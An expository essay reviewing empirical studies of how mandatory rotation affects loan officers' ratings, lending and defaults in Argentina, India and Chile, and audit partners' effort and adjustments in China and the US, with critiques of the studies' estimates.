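Loan officers tell the bank about borrowers through conversations with managers and written recommendations as well as ratings. A more honest rating might therefore repeat what the bank had already heard, in which case lending should not have changed.

Hertzberg and colleagues found that lending did change. They compared how much the bank lent a firm with how much the firm borrowed elsewhere. In the first 21 months of an officer's pairing with a firm, a worse rating had no detectable effect on the bank's lending. From month 22 until the deadline quarter, a worse rating went with noticeably less lending. They estimate that a downgrade of average size for the third year reduced the bank's lending to the firm by 5.2% to 8.5%.

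The bank's total lending to these firms also increased before the deadline. The draft's estimate of the logarithm of lending rises from 0.150 in months 19 to 21 to 0.565 in months 28 to 30. Hertzberg and colleagues round this rise to 0.41 and call it a 41% increase, a shortcut that is accurate only for small changes. A rise of 0.415 in the logarithm means that lending grew by about 51%. They explain the increase by arguing that better information let the bank tell good borrowers from bad ones and lend more to the good ones.

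The timing does not fit very well with the idea that more informative ratings led to more lending. Lending responded most strongly to ratings in months 22 to 24, when the ratings were least informative. The amount of lending had also begun to rise by then, and it drifted down after month 30, when the ratings were far more informative. The quarterly estimates are noisy, and a bank may take time to react, but if that were the reason, lending should have risen after the ratings improved. Officers might also have pushed for new loans as they approached the end of a relationship, because their bonuses depended partly on revenue.

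Hertzberg and colleagues say in the abstract of their 2010 article that rotation made lending decisions more sensitive to officers' reports. They do not mention an increase in total lending there. The increase in sensitivity is also better supported than the increase in total lending, although its timing is no more precise.

### Who delivered the bad news

The draft also shows that more bad news came out before the deadline than after it, as anticipated discovery predicts. Hertzberg and colleagues kept a running total of each officer's downgrades to a 2 or a 3 and averaged it over officers and months. The average was 0.103 for downgrades seven to twelve months before the deadline quarter, 0.436 for those in the six months before it, and 0.043 for those in the six months after it.

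Hertzberg and colleagues conclude that downgrades were ten times as common before the deadline as after it. The true ratio is probably smaller, because earlier downgrades stay in a running total for more months, which raises their average, and because the data end before some of the later officers had completed their six months. The draft also counts the later downgrades a second time, against the officers who had managed the firms before the deadline. That count averages 0.081, which lowers the ratio to about five. Even so, officers about to lose their files reported most of the bad news around the deadline.

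### What a downgrade cost

The dates of the reports cannot explain why officers preferred to report bad news before the handover, so Hertzberg and colleagues looked at the officers' careers. They had no data on pay, so they tracked the size of each officer's portfolio, reasoning that a bank gives more business to people it thinks able. All but one of the officers still worked for the bank at the end of 2004.

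They compared each officer's portfolio with the same officer's portfolio at other times, and allowed six months for the bank to react to a downgrade. They counted a downgrade against the officer who made it, and also counted a successor's downgrade against the predecessor. The table gives the effect of a single downgrade. The simpler estimates adjust only for differences between officers and between months. The fuller ones also adjust for the number of deadlines an officer had passed without a downgrade, and for other banks' ratings of the officer's firms. The percentages are converted from the draft's logarithmic estimates.

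| Measure of portfolio | Officer downgrades the firm before the deadline | Successor downgrades it afterwards | Exposure relative to owning up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms, simpler estimate | −0.104 (10% fewer) | −0.466 (37% fewer) | 4.5 times |
| Number of firms, fuller estimate | −0.145 (13% fewer) | −0.330 (28% fewer) | 2.3 times |
| Total lending, simpler estimate | −0.170 (16% less) | −0.701 (50% less) | 4.1 times |
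| Total lending, fuller estimate | −0.184 (17% less) | −0.681 (49% less) | 3.7 times |

Under the fuller estimate, an officer with ten firms could expect to lose about one after reporting a problem and about three after a successor exposed it. All the estimates in the table are statistically different from zero except the 16% fall in lending after an officer's own downgrade of a firm.

Hertzberg and colleagues are inconsistent about how much more exposure harmed a loan officer's career than owning up did. They put the ratio at two to four in the introduction to the draft and at four to five in the section on careers. The lower range roughly matches the fuller estimates and the higher one the simpler estimates. Across the whole table, the ratio runs from 2.3 to 4.5.

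This ratio determines how likely a successor must be to find a hidden problem for owning up to be the better choice. For the ratios in the table, that threshold is between about 22% and 44%. The model assumes that a successor catches half of hidden problems, which would be enough in every case, but nobody measured the detection chance at the bank.

The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because the ratios in the table leave out what an officer gains by hiding a problem and escaping detection, which is probably a slightly better reputation at the bank. Hertzberg and colleagues allow for this gain in their fuller estimates but do not give its size. If it were worth 5% of a portfolio, the highest threshold would rise from 44% to about 51%, and a successor who caught half of hidden problems would no longer quite meet it.

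The penalty for owning up may be overstated. More than a third of firms with a rating of 2 defaulted within a year, and the bank often moved firms in default to a specialist. An officer with ten firms who downgraded one might lose it only because it later defaulted, which is a 10% fall with no damage to reputation. Hertzberg and colleagues counted only downgrades to a 2 or a 3 to avoid the direct effect of defaults, but this does not exclude later defaults. The penalty for exposure does not have this problem when the firm has already left the officer's portfolio. If the penalty for owning up is overstated, the true ratio is larger than the one in the table, and officers have less reason to hide bad news.

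The evidence that exposure hurt officers' careers has a different weakness, since it depends on few events. An officer's running total of downgrades by successors averaged 0.081 and never exceeded five. The cases successors found may also have been the worst ones, where a firm was in such poor shape that any manager would have lost confidence in the previous officer. Hertzberg and colleagues checked whether the bank simply disliked disagreement between officers, and found that the previous officer's portfolio did not change when a successor gave a firm a better rating.

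In the model, new officers who downgrade a firm should benefit, but none of the estimated effects on their portfolios is distinguishable from zero. A successor therefore had little to gain from reporting a firm's problems and could spare a colleague a large loss by keeping quiet, so the two might agree to hide the bad news. But a successor did have a reason not to wait, since an officer who downgraded a firm seven to twelve months before the deadline quarter, after about two years in charge, had about 8% fewer firms afterwards.

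That 8% is less than the 13% that officers lost for a downgrade in the last six months before the deadline quarter, whereas in the model a later admission does less harm. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that officers bear more responsibility for a firm the longer they have managed it. Given the margins of error, the difference between the two figures may be chance. If it is real, officers who waited must have been hoping that the firm would recover, since waiting did not reduce the penalty for admitting the problem.

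The career results also bear on whether officers downgrade late because they have less reason to do favours for a client they are about to hand over. Officers at this bank who downgraded a client in the middle of a relationship ended up with smaller portfolios. This fits a concern about ability better than one about honesty, because a colluding officer would not make such a downgrade, and a bank worried mainly about collusion should reward it. The treatment of officers whose successors found a hidden problem is less clear evidence, since a bank that suspected collusion would punish them too.

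### Why the oldest officers did not respond

The quarter of officers who were older than 38 in 2000 did not change their ratings as the deadline approached. Hertzberg and colleagues had expected this, because a bank has already seen many of an established officer's loans. One more failure barely changes its opinion, so the officer gains little by admitting it before a successor arrives. The career estimates are consistent with this explanation. Exposure by a successor reduced the number of firms younger officers handled by about 27% and their lending by 45%, but the estimated effect on either measure was close to zero for older officers.

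This explanation does not account for the older officers' earlier ratings. If they had nothing to fear from bad news, they had no reason to hide it, and their ratings should have been frank all along. But adding the draft's estimates for younger officers to its estimated differences for older ones suggests that the older officers' ratings became optimistic in the second year, much as their colleagues' did, and stayed that way through the deadline. The older officers may have believed what they wrote. A deadline would not change the ratings of an officer who was sincerely confident in a long-standing client, and only a newcomer's fresh look would help.

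Officers who had increased their lending to a firm the most during the relationship were more optimistic about it. Between months 16 and 24, their ratings were about twice as far from the baseline as those of other officers, but the difference between the groups had disappeared by the deadline. The reputation explanation predicts this pattern, because officers who have lent more bear more responsibility if the firm fails. Officers who had grown fond of their clients would also be more optimistic. The draft defines these high-lending relationships in three ways: above the median for new lending, in the top quarter, and in the top fifth.

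Hertzberg and colleagues warn that the bank did not assign firms to old and young officers at random. But the two groups looked after similar firms. The median client of a younger officer owed its banks $2.05 million in total, the median client of an older officer owed $2.02 million, and both had a rating of 1.

Portfolio size is a cruder measure of reputation for some officers than for others. Eighteen of the 100 officers left the sample before 2002, and Hertzberg and colleagues mention promotion as one reason why pairings ended without a handover. An officer promoted out of lending would drop out of the career estimates, so the promotion would not be counted as a success.

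### The price of a three-year wait

The three-year rule did not make officers honest throughout a relationship. From about month 19 to month 27, a quarter of the term, the difference between a 1 and a 2 carried little or no information beyond the other banks' ratings. A borrower whose business began to fail in month 20 might keep a good rating for most of a year, while the bank was still making lending decisions.

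Hertzberg and colleagues also cannot show how much bad news the rule brought to light, because every officer at the bank worked under the same three-year limit and none expected to keep their clients indefinitely. Some of the officers who came forward in month 30 might have done so anyway, once they gave up hope that the firm would recover. Others might have spoken sooner without a date to wait for. The study estimates only the effect of approaching the third anniversary, and its authors decline to say whether two years or five would work better. To answer that, they would have needed a second bank with a different rule, or a change in the rule at this one.

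## When the successor cannot verify the file: crop loans in India

Bhowal and colleagues studied a large Indian bank, partly owned by the government, that moves its loan officers to another branch after about three years. The Argentine bank had nearly the same rule, and its officers' ratings became more informative as the three-year date approached. At the Indian bank, however, the loans that officers made as the date approached turned out worse.

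The borrowers were farmers with less than two hectares of land, and the median loan was 30,000 rupees, or about $450. Each loan ran for one year, with the whole sum and interest due at the end. The data cover 43,771 loans that 44 officers made at 14 rural branches between October 2005 and May 2012. Each branch had a single loan officer, the manager, who met every borrower in person and could approve loans of this size alone.

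Officers could learn a lot about these farmers but prove little of it. Farm income is exempt from tax in India, so small farmers file no returns. Few keep accounts, no public credit register covered such small loans, and the borrowers had no savings accounts at the bank. The only verifiable information in the file was whether the farmer had repaid the bank before. Two farmers may both have repaid every earlier loan, but one has relatives who would help after a bad harvest and the other plans to spend the money on a family ceremony. An officer can learn this by asking around the village, but a successor who reads the two files a year later cannot tell the farmers apart or know whether the officer ever asked.

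### Worse loans as the date approaches

Bhowal and colleagues count a loan as a default if the farmer has not repaid it in full by the due date. By that measure, 63% of the loans defaulted. The bank classed 27% as non-performing, which for a rice farmer means more than a year overdue.

In practice, officers who served a full term left between their 33rd and 39th month at a branch, so almost every loan they made from month 27 onwards came due under a successor. Bhowal and colleagues compared the loans made before and after a series of cut-off months. The later loans were no worse when the cut-off was month 26 or earlier. They defaulted more often when it was month 27, and the gap widened at every cut-off up to month 35. If the default rate had jumped once and then stayed level, the gap should have narrowed, because each later cut-off puts more of the bad loans into the earlier group. The last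 loans therefore seem to have been the worst.

The article gives the increases as percentages, but they are percentage points, because the estimates are differences in the share of loans that defaulted. An increase of 10 points on an average of 63% gives roughly 73%, whereas a relative increase of 10% would give 69%. The ranges in the table come from different versions of each calculation, some of which compare only loans to the same farmer.

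| Loans compared | Increase in default rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Made in the last six months of an officer's expected term, against earlier loans | 10 to 11 |
| Made in the last three months, against earlier loans | 14 to 18 |
| Made in the last month, against earlier loans | 22 to 32 |
| Changed hands before the due date, against loans that stayed with one officer | 42 to 48 |
| Made in the last 7 to 30 days before a handover, against loans made just after it | 35 to 43 |
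| Likely to change hands but did not, against loans made in the first two years | 15 to 33 |

The increase of 42 to 48 points for loans that straddled two officers is larger than the difference a manager at head office would have seen, because it is measured against a falling trend. Default rates generally fell the longer an officer stayed at a branch, by 1.7 points a month in the simplest version of the calculation. In that version, a loan made in month 30 was only about 13 points more likely to default than one made in month 12. The size also depends on the method, and a 2014 draft by Bhowal and colleagues, *Soft Information And The Cost Of Job Rotation*, put the increase at 7.5%. But the direction is consistent, since 36 of the 44 officers had higher default rates on the loans that changed hands.

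### Two officers and one outcome

The bank appraised officers every year, partly on how their loans performed, when it could attribute that performance to them. If one officer chose the farmer, kept in touch and collected the money, the bank can judge that officer by the outcome. When the loan changes hands, a default may mean that the first officer chose badly, that the second neglected the farmer, or that the rains failed. No document shows which of these caused the default, so the bank can't fairly blame either officer, and both know this in advance.

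A hypothetical example shows why both officers might then slack. Suppose an officer loses 50 appraisal points if a loan defaults. Choosing borrowers carefully lowers the chance of default by 10 percentage points but takes effort equivalent to 3 appraisal points. If the officer will take all the blame, being careful reduces the expected loss by 0.10 × 50 = 5 points, so the effort is worthwhile. If the bank splits the blame equally between two officers, the reduction is only 2.5 points, which is less than the 3 points of effort. The same applies to the successor, who decides whether to visit the farmer before harvest, if a visit takes the same effort and also lowers the chance of default by 10 percentage points. When both officers skip the work, the loan is 20 percentage points more likely to default, although each would have done their part if solely responsible.

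Bhowal and colleagues call this moral hazard in teams, following Holmstrom. Discussing an earlier draft of the Indian study in *Free-Riding in Teams* (2017), the economist Igor Livshits compared the two officers in the Argentine case to an author and a referee, and those in the Indian case to co-authors. An Argentine successor could show that a firm had been in trouble before the handover, whereas an Indian successor usually inherited a loan whose only result would arrive later, under the successor's own name.

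One solution is to hold both officers fully responsible for the same default, which in the example would make both of them careful again. Livshits mentions a study by Fisman, Paravisini and Vig of another state-owned Indian bank, where officers remained accountable for defaults for three years after they moved to another branch. At that bank, 8.6% of loans were late and 3.6% were seriously overdue. The study covered a wider range of loans, so accountability can't explain all of the difference from 63% and 27%. Officers who must answer for a successor's neglect may also refuse farmers who deserve a loan.

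### The one fact a successor could check

Repayment of earlier loans was on record at the bank, so a successor who found that the outgoing officer had lent to known defaulters in the final months could take the evidence to a manager. Bhowal and colleagues therefore looked at 14,239 loans to repeat borrowers. Loans to farmers who had defaulted on their previous loan were 3 to 5 percentage points less likely than other loans to fall in the officer's last six months, and 2 to 5 points less likely to fall in the last three. The number and value of loans, which managers could also see, did not change significantly as the handover date approached.

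The same officers, at the same branches and under the same rule, seem to have become more careful about what a successor could prove and less careful about the rest. Their late loans went to borrowers who looked safer on paper, but those loans defaulted more often. Anticipated discovery appears to have worked in India, but only for one item in the file. The effect is small compared with the increase in defaults, and an officer who stays for three years might also drop bad payers over time without thinking about a successor. Bhowal and colleagues adjust for length of stay, which reduces that concern but does not remove it.

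### Whether officers really slacked

Other things could make loans go bad around a handover. The outgoing officer might have been evergreening, which means giving borrowers new loans to repay old ones so that defaults stay hidden. Those defaults appear when the successor refuses to continue. The successor might also need time to learn the job, or farmers might feel less obliged to repay a stranger.

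All three explanations require a new officer, so Bhowal and colleagues looked for loans that should have changed hands but did not. An officer who made a loan in month 26 could expect to be gone when it fell due in month 38. Some officers were still there, because the bank cannot move anyone until a replacement is ready. After the fullest adjustment for differences between officers and seasons, the default rate on the loans these officers had expected to hand over was 15 percentage points higher than on loans made in an officer's first two years. Hertzberg and colleagues applied the same reasoning to officers in Argentina who stayed past the deadline.

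Bhowal and colleagues conclude that the outgoing officers had chosen their borrowers carelessly. But the loans came due in the final weeks of a stay that was already past its scheduled end, when the officer might leave at any time and had little reason to pursue late payments. Careless collection could therefore produce the same result. Either way, the cause is the officer's expectation of leaving, since no successor had yet handled the loan.

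Several further comparisons weaken the rival explanations:

- Evergreening needs an earlier loan to hide. Among farmers to whom the outgoing officer had lent only once, the loans that changed hands still defaulted more often.
- If successors were simply inexperienced, their own first loans should have been worse than their predecessors' last ones. They were better, by 35 to 43 points.
- If broken relationships were the cause, farmers who had borrowed from the same officer before should have been the most affected. The estimates show no consistent pattern. In some versions of the calculation these farmers were up to 7 points more affected than others, and in other versions they were less affected, by as much as 48 points.
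- The bank sometimes moved officers early, which left them less time to plan. Among loans that changed hands, those from officers who left on schedule defaulted at least 17 points more often than those from officers whom the bank moved early. The bank did not give its reasons for early moves, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

Bhowal and colleagues also ruled out state elections, which can bring politically motivated lending, and found the same pattern at 13 of the 14 branches.

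Livshits questioned the use of default as the outcome. A farmer who pays a day late costs the bank almost nothing, and loans stayed outstanding for 606 days on average, so the outcome that matters is how much the bank eventually recovers. Bhowal and colleagues partly answer this objection in the published article, where they find similar results using the number of days a loan remained unpaid instead of default.

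Livshits also asked how an officer could affect repayment after the loan was made. Bhowal and colleagues answer that an officer can warn a farmer about the consequences of default and offer easier terms after a bad harvest. Seizing land is politically almost impossible, so officers otherwise rely on local connections and the threat of refusing the next loan.

The evidence that successors also slacked is weaker. Bhowal and colleagues point out that loans made in month 33 and month 36 were about equally certain to change hands, so the outgoing officer had no reason to choose borrowers less carefully in month 36. The successor was responsible for the later loans for longer, and those loans did worse. But an officer who makes a loan in month 33 may still have a few months to look after it, while one who makes it in the last week has none. The worse results could come entirely from the outgoing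 officer having less time to look after the later loans, and Bhowal and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

Successors behaved as if they distrusted what they had inherited. A farmer who had repaid a loan was 4 to 15 percentage points less likely to get another within six months if the loan had changed hands, and those who did get one waited 33 to 40 days longer. A successor who suspected careless lending could not prove it to a manager but could refuse the next loan, so an officer's departure hurt reliable farmers as well as unreliable ones.

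### The cost of a lost relationship

A handover can do damage even if both officers work hard, because some of what the first one knew may be impossible to pass on. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, measured this at BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. They followed about 187,000 borrowers from 2006 to 2008 and compared four reasons for a loan officer's absence. A sick officer has no time to brief a replacement, while one going on maternity leave has months. An officer who resigns has a few weeks and a reputation to protect in a small job market, while one who is dismissed has no reason to help.

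In an ordinary month a client had a 6% chance of getting a new loan from the bank, a 17% chance of getting one elsewhere and a 4% chance of missing a payment. Of clients already more than 60 days late, 33% defaulted. The table shows how these figures changed, in percentage points, while the officer was away or after the officer left permanently.

| Why the officer left | New loan from the bank | New loan elsewhere | Missed payment | Default, if already over 60 days late |
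|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness | −1.2 | +2.2 | +1.0 | no clear change |
| Maternity leave | −1.0 | no clear change | +0.8 | +8.5 |
| Resignation | −0.7 (weak evidence) | no clear change | +1.2 | no clear change |
| Dismissal | −1.8 | no clear change | +0.9 | +12.3 |

When an officer fell ill, clients were about a fifth less likely than usual to get a new loan. Some went to other banks, which were willing to lend to them, so many were probably sound borrowers whom the replacement could not recognise. The drop in lending mainly affected small borrowers and those with low credit scores, about whom the bank had the least information on paper. Clients lost much less credit when an officer resigned. Drexler and Schoar take this as a sign that departing officers can pass on soft information if they have the time and a reason to do it. Only 15 officers resigned, so the evidence for this is limited.

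When an officer was dismissed, however, the approval rate fell by about 7 percentage points under the replacement, and the fall was about 10 points greater for clients who had dealt with the dismissed officer for a long time. Replacements also gave a smaller share of their new loans to borrowers in default than the dismissed officers had, which did not happen after any other kind of departure. Drexler and Schoar suspect that weak officers had been hiding bad decisions by renewing loans to failing old clients. A replacement has good reason to expose these decisions at once and start with a clean portfolio, as Hertzberg and colleagues' theory predicts. Drexler and Schoar think part of the explanation is also that the bank wanted to cut its exposure to a bad officer's clients.

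Clients in default were recorded as more than 90 days late, so a sick officer's replacement could cite their payment history without having met them. For small clients in good standing, the replacement had little information except the officer's opinion.

Recent research suggests that much of a banker's knowledge is still personal. D'Andrea and Stivella (2025), in *Bankers on the Move*, tracked Italian bank managers from 2009 to 2018. Four years after a manager moved to another bank, the chance that one of their former clients borrowed there had risen from 1.3% to 5%. The clients who followed were mostly younger and smaller firms, and they defaulted less than comparable new borrowers, so the managers seem to have taken knowledge of their clients with them. Gong, Ongena and colleagues (2025) studied a large Chinese bank and found that firms usually get a cheaper loan when they switch branches,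 but not if their old branch manager moves with them. They conclude that branches of the same bank only partly share what they know about borrowers.

Staff changes can also harm loans that nobody reassigns. *Loan Officer Specialization and Credit Defaults* (2024) reports that when officers became less specialised by industry, more of their borrowers defaulted, even after the researchers excluded borrowers who had changed officer. In *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025) found that Brazilian banks with higher staff turnover had smaller buffers against losses and lower profits, especially when the turnover was among loan officers. Their study concerns staff who leave a bank, not staff who move between posts within it, so it is only weak evidence about rotation.

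Some of the evidence is more favourable. Sarfo, Musshoff and Weber (2019) found in *Loan officer rotation and credit access* that applicants at a microfinance lender in Madagascar were more likely to get a loan if their officer had changed than similar applicants whose officer had not. In a randomised trial with small businesses, Schoar found in *The Personal Side of Relationship Banking in India* that regular calls from a bank manager improved repayment, whether the caller was always the same person or someone from a small team. A bank where a few employees know each client may therefore lose less when one of those employees moves.

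Deserranno and Stryjan (2019) registered a trial, *Rotation of staff in microfinance*, to compare branches that rotate their officers with similar branches that do not, which none of these studies does. The lender BRAC moved groups of borrowers between officers every six months at 53 randomly chosen branches in Uganda, and stopped all rotation at 53 others for a year. The outcomes include repayment and whether officers overcharge borrowers. The registry entry, from October 2019, gives no results.

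### What a record must contain

More paperwork alone would not have solved the Indian bank's problem. Bhowal and colleagues argue that if farmers had filed tax returns, outgoing officers would have taken care over the returns and still neglected everything else, as they seem to have done with past defaults. Extra documents can also mislead. In Ercole's model of the British health service, a manager who declines to investigate a complaint may add papers that justify the decision, and a successor who cannot tell which papers were written for that purpose treats them as further evidence.

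A successor's discovery threatens a reviewer only if someone who was not there can use the file to show what the reviewer knew and when. The file therefore needs facts from a source the reviewer does not control, such as a payment history, a sales ledger or another lender's rating. It also needs a dated note of what the reviewer did, including whom they visited and what they asked, so that a successor can go back to the same people. The reviewer must not be able to remove or rewrite entries later.

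The outgoing officer should also record judgements in the file, in a form that can turn out to be wrong. "Will repay from the rice harvest in November, and a brother with a shop will cover any shortfall" is easier to test than "reliable farmer" because the successor has a date to watch and a person to ask. Finally, both officers should inspect the loan on the day of the handover and sign a statement of its condition. The outgoing officer is then responsible for any trouble they find that day, and the successor has to explain whatever goes wrong afterwards.

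## Audit partners in their last year with a client

An audit leaves a much better record than a crop loan. The partner in charge must document what the team tested, what it found and why it accepted the company's figures, and these working papers stay with the audit firm when the partner moves on. Under the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US partner can lead the audit of a listed company for at most five years in a row. Another partner, usually from the same firm, then takes over the client and the papers. Like the loan officer, an audit partner may have something to hide, because a partner who approved a doubtful figure in the second year looks bad if a successor shows in the sixth year that it was wrong.

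### The argument about the last year

Supporters of rotation expect partners to be careful in their last year with a client. The Public Oversight Board, which supervised the US profession's own system of quality checks, argued in 2002 that outgoing partners would work harder because they knew the next partner would review their work. They might also be readier to challenge the company's managers. That year Congress replaced the system with a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In a 2011 concept release on whether companies should have to change audit firms as well as partners, the PCAOB asked for research on how rotation affects auditors' diligence towards the end of their term.

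One counterargument is that auditors who are about to lose a client stop caring about it. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, described a hypothetical worst-case auditor to the PCAOB in 2012, though he said he did not think real auditors were like that. In the first two years, this auditor knows too little about the company to find its problems. Towards the end, the auditor knows enough but no longer cares, because he or she will soon have to give up the client. By Pitt's count, a five-year limit could weaken the audits in four of the five years.

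Winn (2014) reports in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* that a former audit partner thought it natural to plan for the next client instead of spending time on one they would soon leave. Winn also cites a 1996 model by Elitzur and Falk in which auditors plan less work as a known end date approaches. But the auditors in that model lose nothing if an audit fails, so it leaves out the damage to reputation that supporters of rotation rely on.

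Auditors' work also gets a good deal of review already, since a second partner has to sign every report and firms inspect samples of their own audits. The incoming partner is one more reader from the same firm. Under the loan officer model, rotation helps only if this extra reader noticeably raises the chance that someone will find and report a hidden problem.

### Audit adjustments in China

Companies draft their own accounts, and auditors check the drafts. Suppose the furniture maker has grown into a listed company and drafts accounts that show a profit of $10 million. Its assets include $2 million owed by a customer who has stopped paying. The auditors think the company will collect only half, so they propose cutting the profit to $9 million. The managers object, and the two sides settle on $9.4 million. The audit adjustment is the difference between the draft profit and the published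 one, here $0.6 million.

An audit adjustment requires the auditor to find an error and insist on correcting it. In 1981, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor does both, which is close to the definition of a successor's detection chance.

An adjustment can also be a quiet way of admitting a mistake. The partner may have let the unpaid debt pass in three earlier audits. If the partner insists on writing it down in the fifth year, the successor inherits cleaner accounts and outsiders see only the final figure. A restatement is much more embarrassing, because the company publicly corrects accounts it has already published, which shows that an earlier audit missed something. Since admitting a mistake through an adjustment probably does the partner little harm, even a modest chance of exposure should be enough to prompt it.

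Researchers can seldom count audit adjustments because draft accounts are private, but audit firms in China report each client's profit before and after the audit to the Ministry of Finance. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used these figures for 6,341 audits in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* They found that adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's final year before a compulsory handover and in the successor's first year.

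Anticipated discovery predicts the increase in the final year. The increase in the successor's first year suggests that departing partners had not corrected everything. But fading loyalty to the client could also produce the final-year increase. Winn mentions laboratory games in which players cooperate less in a round they know is the last, and a departing partner may likewise find it easier to refuse the client's managers.

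### The hours that departing partners planned

Winn studied partners' final year with a client in an experiment with 98 auditors, nearly two-thirds of them partners, from two of the four largest firms and one regional firm. Each played a partner with a large client, a small client and a future client. The partner had spent 1,440 hours on the large client and 352 on the small one in the previous year, and now had between 1,700 and 1,900 hours to divide among all three.

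Winn told some auditors that they would have to give up the large client the next year, and told the others that they would keep it. Winn reminded them that after a rotation the incoming partner would review their work. Winn also varied whether the auditors read that the PCAOB had a low or high chance of inspecting the large client's audit.

The table shows how many hours the auditors added to or cut from the large client, compared with the previous year. It covers 85 auditors, because Winn left out seven who had misremembered their instructions and six who gave extreme answers.

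| | Inspection unlikely | Inspection likely |
|---|---|---|
| Partner keeps the client | −28 hours | +41 hours |
| Partner must leave next year | −62 hours | −7 hours |

Overall, auditors who were about to leave planned 39 fewer hours than those who were staying, a little under 3% of the previous year's total. Those who expected an inspection planned 61 more hours than those who did not. Both differences are statistically significant.

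Winn concludes that the risk of inspection offsets the fall in effort, and departing partners who expected an inspection did plan about as many hours as the year before. But they still planned 48 fewer hours than staying partners who expected one. When inspection was unlikely, the gap was 34 hours. The risk of inspection therefore raised effort in both groups but did not close the gap between them.

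Departing partners planned to spend an average of 93 hours on the future client, compared with 56 for partners who were staying. The difference is almost the same as the number of hours the large client lost, while the small client lost none. In the experiment, departing partners would take over the future client the next year and the others would join it at some later date, so the departing partners had good reason to start reading about it.

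This is less damning than Pitt's account. A partner who leaves one client usually becomes the successor at another, and may spend the hours cut from the old file learning the new one, where another partner may have left something out.

Departing partners also planned to use their remaining time on the large client differently. They allotted 157 hours to documenting the work, compared with 135 for partners who were staying. They cut 30 hours from reviewing the financial statements, 23 from planning and 19 from talking to the client's managers. Winn regards documentation as less useful to the current year's audit than the work it displaced, and therefore considers the change another drawback of rotation.

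But a successor reads the working papers. Auditors who expected an inspection also planned more hours of documentation, which suggests they write more when they expect a critical reader. The crop lenders in India seem to have done something similar when they took care over past defaults, which a successor could check, and neglected the rest. If a departing partner spends the extra time on the papers instead of the accounts, the successor may inherit well-kept papers from a poor audit.

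Winn also asked the auditors what they thought real partners did in their last year. They answered that partners worked slightly harder than usual, by an average of 0.16 on a seven-point scale where zero meant no change. Either they believed this and planned differently themselves, or they did not want to say anything else about their profession.

The experiment also asked the auditors to propose an adjustment. The audit team believed that the large client had set aside $500,000 too little for customers who would not pay, and the finance chief did not want to correct it. Departing partners proposed an average adjustment of $449,000 and the others $438,000, a difference well within the margin of error. The test was weak because the materials described $500,000 as the most likely figure and most auditors proposed amounts close to it.

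The fall in planned hours was significant among the partners but not among the more junior auditors, and it became weaker when Winn added the excluded answers back in. The auditors were also planning a hypothetical year, so Winn could not observe whether they would have cut these hours for a real client or whether their staff would have made up the difference.

### Why the Chinese and American results may differ

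An audit can improve even when the partner spends less time on it. A partner who has audited the furniture maker for four years knows where to look, and may find the unpaid debt in fewer hours. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses confidential PCAOB records on 17,903 audits by six large US firms between 2008 and 2014. Lead partners spent about 15% fewer hours on a client in the fifth year than in the third, a drop of roughly 45 hours from 293 on the median client.

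Gipper and colleagues found no general decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term. They looked at later restatements, the gap between reported profit and cash flow, and problems found by PCAOB inspectors and by the firms' own inspectors. Some tests were more precise than others. The estimate for PCAOB findings can't rule out a rise of about 9 percentage points in the share of faulty audits between the first year and the fifth, compared with an average share of 34%. The researchers also assumed that any change was steady over the whole term, so their estimates could miss a change that happens only in the last year.

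Adjustments can rise even when partners work fewer hours. But efficient partners would only have kept adjustments level, and Lennox and colleagues found an increase, so something about China probably also mattered.

Chinese partners sign their names on the audit report, so anyone who learns of a bad audit knows who was responsible. US partners did not sign at the time of either American study, and investors could look up their names only from 2017. A Chinese partner could therefore suffer more harm outside the firm if a successor discovered a bad audit. Winn adds that investors and others may look harder at accounts around a change of partner, which would give a named partner another reason to take care.

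Winn thinks the role of the Ministry of Finance matters more. The ministry collects profit figures from before and after the audit to choose which audits to inspect. If partners believe inspections are more likely around a change of partner, they may make more adjustments in those years so that an inspection goes smoothly. Fear of the inspector would then explain the increase, even though it coincides with the handover. In the experiment, Winn could vary the risk of inspection separately from rotation, which Lennox and colleagues could not do with their Chinese records.

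China also lets partners return to a client after two years, while US partners must stay away for five. Winn cites a study in which up to 46% of former partners in China returned. Gipper and colleagues found that 46 of the 658 US partners who left a client in 2008, or 7%, were back in 2014. The prospect of returning should make a Chinese partner keener to please the client in the final year, and so less likely to insist on adjustments. This makes it more surprising that adjustments became more frequent.

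### Shadowing and the departing partner's hours

Gipper and colleagues had data on the lead partner's own hours only for 2012 to 2014, and on the combined hours of all partners only for 2008 to 2011. The table shows both, along with the hours of the whole audit team, as percentage differences from the third year of a partner's term, converted from the study's logarithmic estimates.

| Year with the client | Lead partner | All partners together | Whole audit team |
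|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.3% | +3.5% | +2.3% |
| 2 | +1.6% | +0.6% | +1.0% |
| 4 | −4.4% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| 5 | −15.4% | +2.5% | +0.4% |

Some decline in hours is natural as a partner gets to know a client, but learning usually reduces hours most in the early years, and here the largest drop by far comes between the fourth year and the fifth. Lead partners who left early, for reasons such as retirement, promotion or a move to another office, also worked about 11% fewer hours in the year before they left than the normal pattern would predict. Some of these partners were only on temporary leave, which would reduce their hours anyway, but the expectation of leaving seems to matter as well.

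Newer partners cut their hours in the fifth year by about 18%, and experienced ones by 13%. If fear for their careers explained the cuts, newer partners would be expected to cut less, since they have more to lose from a bad discovery. At the Argentine bank, the younger officers, not the older ones, responded to the deadline. Gipper and colleagues attribute the difference between partners to learning, because newer partners spend more time on a client at the start and so have more time to save later.

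Other partners seem to make up the lost hours. The combined hours of all partners rose slightly in the fifth year, although the increase is only weakly distinguishable from zero. Gipper and colleagues attribute the increase to shadowing, in which the incoming partner works alongside the outgoing one before the handover. At large clients, where firms may begin to arrange shadowing up to two years ahead, total partner hours rose by 3.7% in the fifth year, and the new lead partner did not need noticeably more time in the first year. At small clients, total partner hours did not rise, and new lead partners spent about 6% more time in their first year than in their third.

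At small clients, though, total partner hours did not fall either, while the lead partner's hours dropped almost as much as at large ones. Someone else may have been filling in there too. The figures for lead partners and for all partners come from different years, so habits may also have changed in between.

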